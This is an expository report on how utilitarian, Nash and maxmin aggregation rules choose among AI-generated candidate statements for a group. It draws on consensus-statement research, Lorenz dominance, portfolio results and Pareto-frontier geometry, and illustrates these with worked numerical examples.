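# When the choice of aggregation rule changes which AI output a group receives

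## What are the three rules, and how do they choose an AI output?

An aggregation rule turns the preferences of several people into one choice for all of them. Voting systems are the best-known examples. Social choice theory, the field that studies these rules, also covers rules that combine numbers instead of votes, where each number measures or estimates how much a person likes an option. In the 2020s, AI researchers began to apply these numerical rules to texts. For example, a language model can write many versions of a joint statement for a group that disagrees about taxes, and a rule can then pick the version that the group receives.

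Three rules recur in this work. The utilitarian rule picks the text with the highest sum of readers' scores, the Nash rule picks the text with the highest product of those scores, and the maxmin rule picks the text whose least satisfied reader has the highest score. Economists usually call these scores utilities, and machine-learning researchers call them rewards. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) treats those words, along with "payoff", as often interchangeable. This report uses "score" for all of them.

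### From a pool of texts to a single one

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built a complete system of this kind at the AI laboratory DeepMind and describe it in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Their participants, all in the United Kingdom, worked in groups of four or five. Each member read a question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads, and wrote a short paragraph in reply. A language model with 70 billion parameters then used the question and the replies to generate a pool of 16 candidate statements.

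Next, a second trained model, called a reward model, used each member's paragraph to predict how much that member would agree with each candidate. With five members and 16 candidates, this produced 80 scores, five for each candidate. The aggregation rule combined each candidate's five scores into one number, and the candidate with the highest number won. The members then rated the winner, along with statements from rival systems, on a seven-point scale.

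Each participant rated six statements, which gives 15 pairs. After discarding ties, the researchers trained the reward model to predict which statement in a pair a participant had rated higher, given what that participant had written. Because the model takes one person's opinion at a time, it gives each statement a separate score for each person, and the rules aggregate these scores. A reward model for a generic user gives each text only one score, so every rule picks the same text.

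When the group is a single person, the procedure is called best-of-N. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes it as drawing N responses, scoring them with a reward model and keeping the top one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which is unknown, from the learned estimate used to select a response. The same distinction applies to groups, and the estimate can be rough. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) tested a method that takes four statements and keeps the one with the highest score from its least satisfied member. Each member's score depended on the statement's probability under a language model prompted with that member's opinion. When they compared scores of this type with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, the correlation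 was positive but "still somewhat low".

The aggregation rule applies only after one model has written the candidate outputs and another has scored them, so Bakker and colleagues could change the rule without retraining either model. If two rules use the same candidates and scores, any difference in the output the group receives comes from how the rules combine the scores.

It also matters that everyone gets the same text, because someone who dislikes it has no alternative. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) instead studies how to choose a slate of several statements within a word budget, so that a tenth of the people have roughly a tenth of the slate. Someone who dislikes one statement on the slate may find another that represents their views.

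### What each rule maximises, and why

Write u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the scores that the n members of a group give to one candidate. Each rule computes one number from them and picks the candidate for which that number is highest:

- utilitarian: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- Nash: u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ
- maxmin: the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

The sum rule chooses the output with the highest total satisfaction, counting a point of satisfaction the same whoever gets it. Dividing the total by n to get the mean doesn't change the choice as long as the group stays the same size, as the economist Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. In his best-known argument for the rule, from 1955, someone has to choose between social arrangements with an equal chance of ending up as any person in them. A rational chooser maximises expected utility, which in that position is the mean of everybody's utility.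 The essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes the passage.

The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and he arrived at the minimum rule, or maximin, which judges an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) presents Rawls and Harsanyi as opponents over the same kind of thought experiment. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls called maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things", and he defended the standard of fairness on separate grounds. He therefore resisted the reading that he was just more afraid of bad luck than Harsanyi.

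According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Rawls focused on primary goods, the basic things a person needs for a decent life, rather than on welfare. A system that maximises the lowest predicted agreement with a paragraph about speed limits shares the form of his principle but little of its substance. Blair and Larson justify using the minimum more directly, on the grounds that a consensus statement ought to be acceptable to all the parties.

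The product comes from bargaining theory. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who must choose one of several ways to cooperate. Each person's score is zero if they make no deal, so the scores measure gains. Nash required that no available deal be better for both people than the solution, that the solution treat two people in symmetrical positions alike, and that removing rejected deals not change the solution. The unit for each person's scores is arbitrary, so he could rescale them until the deal with the highest product gave each person exactly 1. No available deal can then be worth more than 2 in total, because a lottery with a small chance of such a deal, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product above 1. If every deal worth up to 2 were available, the set would be symmetrical and the solution would have to be (1, 1). Removing the deals that aren't actually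 available doesn't change that, so the solution is the deal with the highest product.

This proof depends on lotteries. A pool of 16 texts has no options between the texts, so the proof does not apply to it as it stands. Nash also did not propose the product as a measure of a group's welfare. Moore and colleagues credit Kaneko and Nakamura with using it that way.

What recommends the product for a group is that it sits between the other two rules. Maximising it amounts to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the scores, so proportional changes are what count: taking one member from 1 to 2 is worth as much as taking another from 4 to 8. Members with low scores therefore weigh more than they do in the sum, though they are not the only ones who count, as they are under maxmin. (The name is a trap for readers of AI papers. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* it refers to the Nash equilibrium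 of a game between responses, which is a different idea.)

Each rule also requires something different of the scores. Harsanyi explains that the sum requires an extra point to be worth the same for every member, and the minimum requires members' score levels to be comparable. The product requires every score to be positive.

### Three candidates, three winners

In the pool below, three members score three candidates, and each rule picks a different one.

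| Candidate | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | **19** | 81 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | **126** | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | **4** |

The utilitarian rule picks A, which delights two members and gives the third next to nothing. The maxmin rule picks C, which nobody likes much. The economist Moulin writes in *Cardinal Welfarism* that maximizing the sum may sacrifice one person's welfare to the total, while maximizing the minimum may give up a great deal of joint welfare to help the worst-off. In this example, choosing C over A lifts member 3 by three points but lowers the total by seven. The Nash rule picks B, which lifts member 3 by two points compared with A and lowers the total by three.

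All three choices, A, B and C, lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no option in the pool is Pareto superior to any of them. One option is Pareto superior to another if nobody likes it less and at least one person likes it more. Replacing an option on the frontier with another candidate can therefore help one member only by hurting another. This holds for all three choices because members 1 and 2 rank them in that order and member 3 ranks them in reverse.

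When member 3 gives A a score of 1, each rule picks a different candidate. If that score rises to 2, A's product rises to 162 and the Nash rule switches to A, while the maxmin rule still picks C. If it rises to 5, A has a sum of 23, a product of 405 and a minimum of 5, and all three rules pick it. Every member then prefers A to both of its rivals, so A is the only candidate left on the frontier.

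### One formula for all three

The rules are settings of a single formula, which Bakker and colleagues write in this form:

W_α(u₁, …, uₙ) = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α is the degree of inequality aversion. At α = 0, the exponents are 1 and W is the mean. At α = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so W is defined as the limit, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. As α grows without bound, W approaches the lowest score. Moulin writes p for the exponent 1 − α, so in his notation the utilitarian rule is p = 1 and the Nash rule is p = 0.

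For candidate A in the table, W falls from 6.33 at α = 0 to 4.33 at α = 1, and approaches 1 as α grows further. For C, W stays at 4 because everybody has the same score. A wins when α is below about 0.65, and B wins from there to about 4.3. C wins above that, where the aversion to inequality is much stronger than the Nash rule's (α = 1).

There are many other ways to move from a mean to a minimum, but Moulin gives a reason to use this one. The rules with a finite α of zero or more are the only continuous rules that treat members alike, count any member's gain as an improvement, and meet three further conditions. First, a member who has the same score under two candidates does not affect the comparison between them. Second, multiplying everybody's scores by the same positive number does not change how the candidates compare. Third, narrowing the gap between two members without changing their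 total never counts as a loss.

Strictly, the limit of the family is leximin, which compares the lowest scores first, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. Rawls endorsed this version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Moulin illustrates it with an office where five people must share one of six programmes of background music. Every programme gives somebody a score of 0, so all six tie under both the minimum and the product. Leximin picks a programme that pleases three of the five people, while the sum picks one that pleases only two, because one of those two likes it very much.

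### What it means for the rule to matter

The claim that the choice of rule matters can mean that the rules pick different texts, that members end up better or worse off, or that people can tell the difference. An experiment may establish one of these without establishing the others.

Running two rules on the same pool and comparing the winners shows whether they choose different texts. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *GT-HarmBench*, using 1,535 two-player scenarios about AI risks, each with four possible outcomes. The three rules selected the same best outcomes in 90% of the scenarios. All the exceptions were versions of the game of Chicken, where the sum often ties two outcomes and the other rules select one. Because the rules agreed so often, they reported only the utilitarian measure in their main results.

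The rules can choose different texts without leaving anyone better or worse off, as may happen when a pool contains two paraphrases of the same statement with nearly equal scores. In the table the difference is large, since replacing A with C lowers the scores of members 1 and 2 by five points each. But a reward model's scores are predictions, and the members' actual satisfaction may change by less, or in the other direction.

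Whether people can tell the difference depends on the people and on how the researchers ask. Moore and colleagues showed participants proposals with the numbers written out and asked which was the best compromise. Bakker and colleagues asked participants to rate finished statements, and had them rate each one twice because the same person does not always give the same number. A real improvement can go unnoticed if it is smaller than that variation. When they compared rules from this family, they detected no reliable difference in the groups' average or lowest ratings, but the rules may still have picked different texts.

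## When must the three rules pick the same output?

For some pools, the three rules must pick the same output, and anyone who has the scores can check this before any text is shown. Several conditions guarantee this agreement. The strictest is that every member likes the same candidate best, while the weaker ones allow some members to prefer another candidate.

### A favourite of every member

Suppose every member gives candidate X at least as high a score as any other candidate. Replacing a rival with X then lowers nobody's score, so the sum, the product and the minimum can't fall. X therefore wins or ties under all three rules. In the earlier example, A won under all three once member 3's score for it rose to 5. The scores (9, 1) and (5, 1), by contrast, tie under the minimum rule, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of (9, 1).

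Because the rules don't depend on who gives which score, they can agree even when the members have different favourites. Say three members give X the scores 7, 3 and 5, and give Y the scores 2, 6 and 4. Member 2 prefers Y by three points. But sorted from lowest to highest, X's scores are (3, 5, 7) and Y's are (2, 4, 6), so X is ahead in every position, which economists call rank dominance. Every rule in the family must therefore rank X at least as high as Y.

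### Comparing running totals

If Y's sorted scores are (2, 6, 6), rank dominance no longer holds, because Y has the higher middle score. X still wins under every rule, and running totals of the sorted scores, starting from the lowest, show why.

| Sorted scores | Lowest | Lowest two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 7) | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| (2, 6, 6) | 2 | 8 | 14 |

One candidate has generalised Lorenz dominance over another if its running total of group members' utilities, added from lowest to highest, is at least as high at every step. The first step compares the lowest utilities, as the maxmin rule does, and the last compares the full totals, as the utilitarian rule does. The middle steps matter for rules between these two.

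The Nash rule maximises the sum of the logarithms of the scores. When the scores change from (2, 6, 6) to (3, 5, 7), the rise in the lowest score from 2 to 3 adds 0.41 to that sum, which more than offsets the 0.18 lost when the middle score falls from 6 to 5. The rise in the highest score from 6 to 7 adds another 0.15.

The general proof has the same form. For any finite α, the rule is equivalent to maximising a sum in which an extra point for a member with a high score adds no more than an extra point for a member with a low score. If the running totals never fall behind, gains among lower scores have already matched every point lost, and points there add at least as much to the sum. The result for the maxmin rule follows directly from the first step.

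This comparison comes from the study of incomes. An ordinary Lorenz curve plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest tenth of the population, the poorest fifth, and so on. Bellù and Liberati (2005), in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, give an example of how shares can mislead. If five people earn 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, cutting the top income to 13 makes the shares more equal but helps nobody. Shorrocks avoided this problem in *Ranking Income Distributions* (1983) by multiplying the curve by the average income, which turns shares back into amounts. Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, credit the result for populations of equal size to Tomić, who published it in 1949.

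Trannoy and Weymark's statement of the theorem also includes the converse. If dominance fails, some increasing concave function (one where each extra point adds no more than the one before) gives the other candidate a higher total. But that function may lie outside the α family, so the three rules can agree without dominance. For example, (3, 3, 9) beats (2, 5, 7) on the sum, the product and the minimum, and at every other α. Dominance still fails, because the lowest two scores add up to 6 for (3, 3, 9) and 7 for (2, 5, 7). A rule that counts every score above 5 as 5 would pick (2, 5, 7).

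In *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure*, Robert Moore reports that generalised Lorenz dominance ranked about 82–84% of pairs in two international data sets, while rank dominance ranked 75–78%. These figures are a poor guide to how often dominance holds among AI outputs. Average incomes differ enormously between countries, which makes dominance easier, while drafts from one model may have similar averages. Also, a winner in a pool of 16 has to dominate 15 rivals rather than one.

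### Why a third member makes a difference

A group with two members has only two running totals, the minimum and the sum. A candidate that is best on both dominates every rival, so the Nash rule must pick it too.

There is also a direct proof. Suppose both scores are positive, and let m be the lower score and S their sum, so that the product is m(S − m). Raising S while m stays fixed increases the product. Raising m while S stays fixed also increases it, because the two scores move closer together. So a candidate with the highest S and the highest m also has the highest product. This makes two-player data, such as the scenarios in *GT-HarmBench*, a lenient test of whether the rules agree, because whenever the sum and the minimum share a winner, the product must have the same winner.

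With three members it does. Compare these two candidates:

| Scores | Sum | Product | Minimum | Lowest two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1, 10) | **12.2** | 12.1 | **1.1** | 2.2 |
| (1, 5, 5) | 11 | **25** | 1 | **6** |

The first candidate wins on the sum because one member loves it, and on the minimum by a tenth of a point. The second candidate, (1, 5, 5), gives the middle member 5 instead of 1.1, which changes the winner under the product but not under the sum or the minimum. It therefore wins under the Nash rule, and it also wins for every other α from about 0.29 to about 8.3. An experimenter who found that the utilitarian and maxmin rules always chose the same text could not conclude that the rules between them would choose it too. If one candidate dominated on the running totals, the experimenter would know that they did. Otherwise, the experimenter would have to compute the other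 rules' choices.

### Yes-or-no approval

Suppose each member either approves of a text, scored 1, or disapproves, scored 0. The sum is then the number of approvals. The minimum and the product are both 1 if everyone approves and 0 otherwise.

If everyone approves of some text, all three rules pick it. If no text has unanimous approval, the Nash and maxmin rules score every candidate at zero. Under those rules, in a group of five, a text with four approvals ties with a text that nobody likes, while the utilitarian rule picks the text with four. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) point out in *Fair mixing* that the utilitarian rule amounts to approval voting.

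Unlike in the last table, the other two rules don't pick a different winner here, because they tie. With the usual tie-breaks, they also pick the text with the most approvals. Leximin, which breaks ties in maxmin, ranks (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) above (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Brandl, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) defines the Nash rule so that it first maximises the number of people with a positive value, then the product of the positive values. For a single text, the first step already selects the one with the most approvals. Scoring approval as 2 and disapproval as 1 also breaks the Nash tie in favour of that text, because each approval doubles the product, but plain maxmin still ties.

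All this assumes that an approval is worth the same whoever gives it. Suppose instead that member 1 scores each text either 8 or 1, while members 2 and 3 score each text either 3 or 1. A text that only member 1 likes gets (8, 1, 1), with a sum of 10 and a product of 8. A text that only members 2 and 3 like gets (1, 3, 3), with a sum of 7 and a product of 9. Between these two texts, the utilitarian rule picks the first and the Nash rule picks the second.

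### Dividing goods is easier

A much stronger result holds when a group divides indivisible goods that each person values at either 0 or 1. Brandl and colleagues consider this case, where a person's score is the number of valued goods they receive. The Nash rule, leximin and every rule that maximises a sum of strictly concave functions all choose the same divisions. These divisions also have the highest possible total score, because any Pareto-optimal division gives each valued good to someone who values it.

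In one example, person 1 approves of goods 1 to 4 and person 2 approves of goods 3 to 8. If person 1 gets only goods 1 and 2 and person 2 gets the rest, their scores are 2 and 6. Person 1 also values goods 3 and 4, so moving those two goods to person 1 makes the scores 4 and 4. The total stays at 8, while the product rises from 12 to 16 and the minimum from 2 to 4. In larger groups, a transfer may have to pass through several people, each handing on a good that the next one values. A Pareto-optimal division maximises the Nash product exactly when no such chain leads from one person to another who has at least two fewer valued goods.

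The three rules also agree when people want only so many items or can't use some of them together, such as students who can't take two courses at the same hour. Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations for Matroid Rank Valuations*, proved this for valuations in which each extra item adds either 0 or 1 and never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2020), in *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations*, showed that under the same conditions some division always dominates all the others in its running totals. According to *Truthful and Fair Mechanisms for Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2021), a division in which nobody receives an item useless to them maximises the Nash product exactly when it dominates in this way. The rules therefore agree for the reason already given, and goods are special because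 a dominating option always exists under these conditions. Benabbou and colleagues found that, even with goods, Nash and leximin can choose different divisions once an approved item is worth more to one person than to another.

Members can't transfer parts of a shared text to one another, because every member receives all of it. A change that pleases one member may annoy several others or none. Suppose each draft makes ten points and a member's score is the number of points they approve of. Each approval is still binary, but three drafts can score (9, 9, 1), (7, 6, 3) and (4, 4, 4), as in the earlier example where each rule picked a different winner.

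The three rules can still disagree when a group alternates between texts. Aziz and colleagues studied groups that divide time or probability among shared outcomes, with each member either liking or disliking each outcome. Suppose nine people like only text A and a tenth likes only text B. The utilitarian rule always shows A. The egalitarian rule shows each text half the time, because the number of people in each camp doesn't affect its result. The Nash rule shows A 90% of the time and B 10%, in proportion to the size of the camps. If the group could receive only one text, the tie-breaks would make all three rules choose A.

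### Close enough under every rule

Even when the rules pick different texts, one text may do almost as well as the winner under each rule. The formula W from the previous section can measure this because it puts every rule on the same scale as the scores.

If all the scores in a pool lie between two positive numbers L and U, then W does too, for every candidate and every α. Any choice therefore achieves at least L/U of the best possible W, whatever the rule. This guarantees only one seventh if the scores span a seven-point scale, but 91% if they all lie between 5 and 5.5. The guarantee doesn't apply to the raw product. With five members and scores between 4 and 6, W can differ by a factor of at most 1.5, but the product can differ by a factor of 7.6.

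Running totals often give a better guarantee than L/U. If a candidate's running total is at least 90% of the highest in the pool at every step, dividing its scores by 0.9 would make it dominate every rival, so its W must be at least 90% of the best at every α. In the three-member example, the running totals of (1, 5, 5) are 1, 6 and 11, and the highest available are 1.1, 6 and 12.2. The lowest of the three ratios is 0.90, so (1, 5, 5) achieves at least 90% of the best W under any rule in the family, whereas L/U guarantees only 10%. This holds even though the utilitarian and maxmin rules would both pick the other text.

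*Balancing Notions of Equity* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2023) describes the equivalent result for costs and shows that a good compromise does not always exist. When the costs are job completion times, some schedule is always within a factor of 4 of the best for every measure in a broad class that includes the total and the maximum. But the factor can grow with the square root of the number of machines when the costs are the loads on machines of different speeds. This is why there is interest in portfolios, which are small sets of options that include a good one for each rule.

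Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses a sequence of actions and several groups each receive their own reward. They looked for a set of policies such that, for every α from zero to infinity, at least one policy in the set achieves a fraction c of the best possible W. If each reward lies between L and U, the size they need is of the order of

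ln(U/L) / ln(1/c).

The argument relies on W never falling as inequality aversion falls. If we start with the best policy under maxmin and lower α towards zero, that policy's W cannot fall, so the policy remains good enough, and the portfolio needs no other, until the best achievable W has grown by a factor of 1/c. The best W starts no lower than L and ends no higher than U, so it can grow by that factor at most ln(U/L)/ln(1/c) times.

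The same reasoning holds for texts. With scores from 1 to 7 and c = 0.9, it requires 19 candidates, so it doesn't apply to a pool of 16. With scores from 4 to 6, four candidates are enough.

Kim and colleagues start at a high but finite α (about 16 for five groups and c = 0.9), beyond which W is already within a factor c of the minimum. They find the best policy there, then use a line search to see how far below that α it remains adequate. The search keeps two settings of α, a near one and a far one, with the far one initially at zero. If the policy's W at the near setting is at least c times the best W at the far setting, the policy is adequate for every α between them, and the search stops. Otherwise, if the policy's W at the near setting is at least √c times the best W at the midpoint, the near setting moves to the midpoint, and if not, the far one does. When the search stops, the best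 policy at the far setting joins the portfolio, and the process repeats until α reaches zero. The √c test speeds up the search but guarantees less distance between policies, so the bound in their proof is roughly twice the simple count above.

They tried this on three problems: a simulated taxi serving four routes, simulated disaster relief for 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, and an Indian health programme that must decide which mothers receive a call from a health worker. In each, the algorithm chose from a finite set of existing policies, which is similar to choosing from a pool of texts. The table gives the fraction of the best W that each portfolio reached at its worst α, which the researchers estimated on a grid of settings.

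| Policies in portfolio | Disaster relief | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| Largest tested | 1.000 (5 policies) | 1.000 (7 policies) | 0.99 (10 policies) |

In the health programme, a single policy was within 8% of the best under every rule, so the choice of rule could make little difference to W. In the taxi problem, one policy fell a third short at its worst, and three were needed to come close. (The dip at two policies is probably noise. Kim and colleagues attribute a similar dip at eight to randomness in the learning algorithm and the difficulty of finding exactly optimal policies.) Policies chosen at random did much worse, with five reaching only 0.627 in disaster relief.

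The single-policy figures depend on which policy the algorithm happens to pick. A version that uses less computation runs a fixed number of optimisations where coverage looks weakest. In disaster relief, it reached 0.885 with one policy, against 0.706 for the main algorithm. In the health programme, it built a portfolio of seven policies with seven optimisations, compared with 69 for the main algorithm, and still reached 0.990.

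Two texts can both reach a high fraction of the best W but benefit different members. In a group of two, for example, texts with scores of (4, 6) and (6, 4) are equal under every rule in the family, but if one replaces the other, one member loses two points and the other gains two.

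## How does the shape of the trade-off between members decide what each rule picks?

When a group has two members, each candidate output is a point on a graph, with member 1's score u₁ on the horizontal axis and member 2's score u₂ on the vertical axis. The Pareto frontier is the upper-right edge of these points. Moving right along it helps member 1 and hurts member 2, and its slope is the rate of exchange between their scores. A pool of 16 texts has only a few separate points, but we start with a smooth curve because we can then write down the rate of exchange at the point each rule picks.

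### Where each rule stops on a smooth curve

Suppose the curve bulges away from the origin, so that it gets steeper towards the right. Moving right along it raises the total as long as member 1 gains more than member 2 loses, so the utilitarian rule picks the point where the two amounts are equal, which is where the slope is −1.

The Nash rule compares gains and losses as proportions of what each member already has. If member 1 has 6 points and member 2 has 3, a gain of 0.2 for member 1 balances a loss of 0.1 for member 2. The rule therefore picks the output where the slope of the trade-off curve is −u₂/u₁.

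The maxmin rule picks the point where the frontier crosses the line of equal scores, u₁ = u₂, whatever the rate of exchange there. *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), a study of bargaining over general-purpose AI models, briefly proves that any other point on the frontier gives one of the two members less. If the frontier never reaches the line because member 1 always scores higher, the rule picks the end that is best for member 2.

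For any finite α above zero, the rule picks the point where the frontier's slope is −(u₂/u₁)^α. This is the Nash condition at α = 1, and it approaches the utilitarian condition as α falls to zero. Where the two members' scores are equal, u₂/u₁ is 1, so the required slope is −1 for every such α. The three rules therefore pick the same point if the frontier's slope is −1 where the scores are equal.

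A frontier that is symmetric about the line always meets this condition. Swapping the two members turns the slope s at the crossing into 1/s, but symmetry keeps the slope the same, and −1 is the only negative number equal to its own reciprocal. Symmetry isn't necessary, though, because only the slope at the crossing matters.

The same conditions imply that, on a smooth curve, two of the rules can't agree while the third differs, except possibly at the curve's ends. If Nash and maxmin pick the same point, u₂/u₁ is 1 there, so the slope is −1 and the utilitarian rule picks it too. If Nash and the utilitarian rule pick the same point, u₂/u₁ must be 1, so the scores are equal and maxmin picks it too. Rachmilevitch (2015), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, proved these results for two members and showed that the Nash point lies between the other two when they differ.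 For example, suppose the utilitarian point favours member 1. Between the point of equal scores and the utilitarian point, the curve's steepness rises from below 1 to exactly 1, while u₂/u₁ falls from 1 to something lower. The Nash point is where the two are equal, which must happen somewhere in between.

### An ellipse and a circle

One example is the frontier u₁²/4 + u₂² = 1, a quarter of an ellipse on which member 1 can score up to 2 and member 2 up to 1. Its slope at any point is −u₁/(4u₂).

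| Rule | Slope | u₁ | u₂ | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | 1.79 | 0.45 | **2.24** | 0.80 |
| Nash | −1/2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.12 | **1.00** |
| Maxmin | −1/4 | 0.89 | **0.89** | 1.79 | 0.80 |

The maxmin rule picks a point where member 1 would still gain about four points for every point member 2 gave up. The Nash rule picks the point where that rate has fallen to two for one, and the utilitarian rule picks the point where it has fallen to one for one. The total is only 0.12 lower at the Nash point than at the utilitarian point, but it is another 0.33 lower at the maxmin point.

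On this ellipse, member 1's score is 4^(1/(1+α)) times member 2's. The ratio is 4 under the utilitarian rule and 2 under the Nash rule. The two scores are within 10% of each other only once α reaches about 13.5.

On the circle u₁² + u₂² = 1, all three rules pick (0.71, 0.71). Halving member 1's scores turns the ellipse into this circle, so whether the rules disagree can depend on the scores' units alone.

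A stronger bulge brings the utilitarian and Nash points closer together. If fourth powers replace the squares, so that the frontier is u₁⁴/16 + u₂⁴ = 1, the utilitarian rule picks (1.84, 0.73) and the Nash rule picks (1.68, 0.84), and their totals differ by only 0.05. The maxmin rule picks (0.98, 0.98), with a total 0.60 below the utilitarian one. The extra bulge lets member 1 go well above 1 with only a small loss to member 2, but the maxmin rule doesn't allow even that loss.

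### Straight lines and corners

On a straight frontier with a slope of −1, every point has the same total score, so the utilitarian rule ranks them all equally. If the line runs from axis to axis, the Nash and maxmin rules both pick the point where the members' scores are equal.

If the line tilts slightly, the utilitarian rule picks the end with the higher total. On the line from (10, 0) to (0, 9), it picks (10, 0), while Nash picks the midpoint (5, 4.5) and maxmin picks (4.74, 4.74). If the second end rises from (0, 9) to (0, 11), the utilitarian choice switches to (0, 11), and member 1 goes from 10 to 0. The Nash choice moves only to (5, 5.5), and the maxmin choice to (5.24, 5.24).

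Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, measured how far apart such choices can be. He scaled the scores so that each person's best possible score is 1, then looked for the convex set of options (one with no dents) that puts two rules' choices farthest apart. The utilitarian point can be as far as 0.71 from either the Nash point or the point of equal scores. The distance approaches 0.71 when the frontier is a nearly straight line from (0, 1) to (1, ε), where ε is tiny. The utilitarian rule then gives person 1 their best possible score and person 2 almost nothing, while the other two rules pick points near (0.5, 0.5).

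Steinerberger relates this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", someone who gains so much from other people's sacrifices that maximising the sum means sacrificing everybody to them. In Steinerberger's example, the monster needs only the slightest advantage. The utilitarian rule raises the total by only about ε/2 compared with the other rules, but it moves about half a point from one person to the other, so a large difference to the members may barely change the total.

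The Nash point and the point of equal scores are never more than 0.37 apart in these sets. They are farthest apart on a frontier that runs flat from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1) and then falls in a straight line to (1, 0). Maxmin picks (0.67, 0.67) there, while the Nash and utilitarian rules both pick the corner at (0.5, 1). The slope jumps at the corner from 0 to −2, so rules that would pick points with different slopes in that range on a smooth frontier all pick the corner. Treutlein (2023) makes the same observation in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* about sums that give members different weights. A finite pool consists entirely of corners, which is why two rules can pick the same text when the third picks another.

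With three members, the Nash rule need not give each person an amount between what the utilitarian and maxmin rules would give them. Rachmilevitch (2023) used a flat frontier to show this in a later paper, *The Nash Bargaining Solution*. If the frontier's corners are (12, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 2), the utilitarian rule picks (12, 0, 0), the Nash rule picks (4, 2, 0.67), and maxmin gives everyone 1.33. Member 2 does best under the Nash rule.

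### A dent in the frontier

Now take a pool of three texts, with scores of (10, 2) for A, (5, 5) for B and (2, 9) for C. None is better than another for both members, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. But B lies below the straight line from A to C, so the frontier has a dent at B.

| Text | Scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2) | **12** | 20 | 2 |
| B | (5, 5) | 10 | **25** | **5** |
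| C | (2, 9) | 11 | 18 | 2 |

The utilitarian rule would not pick B however it weighted the two members. If member 1 has weight w and member 2 has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are 2 + 8w for A, 5 for B and 9 − 7w for C. B beats A only if w is below 0.375, and beats C only if w is above 0.571. Even at 0.467, the weight most favourable to B, A and C both score 5.73.

Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line in from the upper right until it touches a point, with the weights setting the line's slope. The line always touches A or C before it reaches B, which sits in the dent. The points with a product of 25 form a curve that bends towards the origin and passes through B, with A and C below it. Rules in the α family pick B once α exceeds about 0.65.

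How good the compromise text, B, has to be depends on the rule. If B scores b for both members, maxmin picks it when b exceeds 2. The Nash rule picks it when b exceeds 4.47, the square root of A's product, and the unweighted sum picks it only when b exceeds 6. Between 5.73 and 6, a weighted sum with the right unequal weights would also pick it.

This limitation of weighted sums is well known in engineering, where designers trade off aims such as weight and stiffness. The classic reference is Das and Dennis (1997), *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls points like B "unsupported" and notes that in discrete or non-convex sets, weighted sums recover only the supported points. If the set is convex, weighted sums can reach every point on the frontier, each with a suitable choice of weights, according to a theorem in *Novel insights into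 Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026). The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) adds that weighted sums tend towards extreme solutions, as happens here.

AI researchers face the same problem when they train a model on several rewards at once. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained language models to solve problems correctly, briefly and clearly. They argued that fixed weights cannot reach the parts of the frontier that curve inward, so they adjusted the reward during training. In one comparison on mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0%, average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens, and clarity improved slightly.

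That result is weaker evidence about dents than it looks. An exact optimum of a weighted sum with positive weights is always on the frontier, so no other model could beat it on all three aims. If the new method beat the fixed-weight model on all three, the fixed-weight training had stopped short of its optimum, which can happen with or without a dent.

A dent also requires the objectives to conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which evolves the software around AI agents, uses a method that can reach dented regions but notes that this matters only when the objectives trade off. On one benchmark, the frontier held only two options in early rounds, and by the last round one option was best on both objectives.

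### Drawing lots between two texts

The group could also fill the dent by drawing lots between A and C. With even odds, member 1 has an expected score of (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and member 2 has an expected score of (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5. Both members do better in expectation than with B, but whichever output is drawn, one of them ends up with a score of 2.

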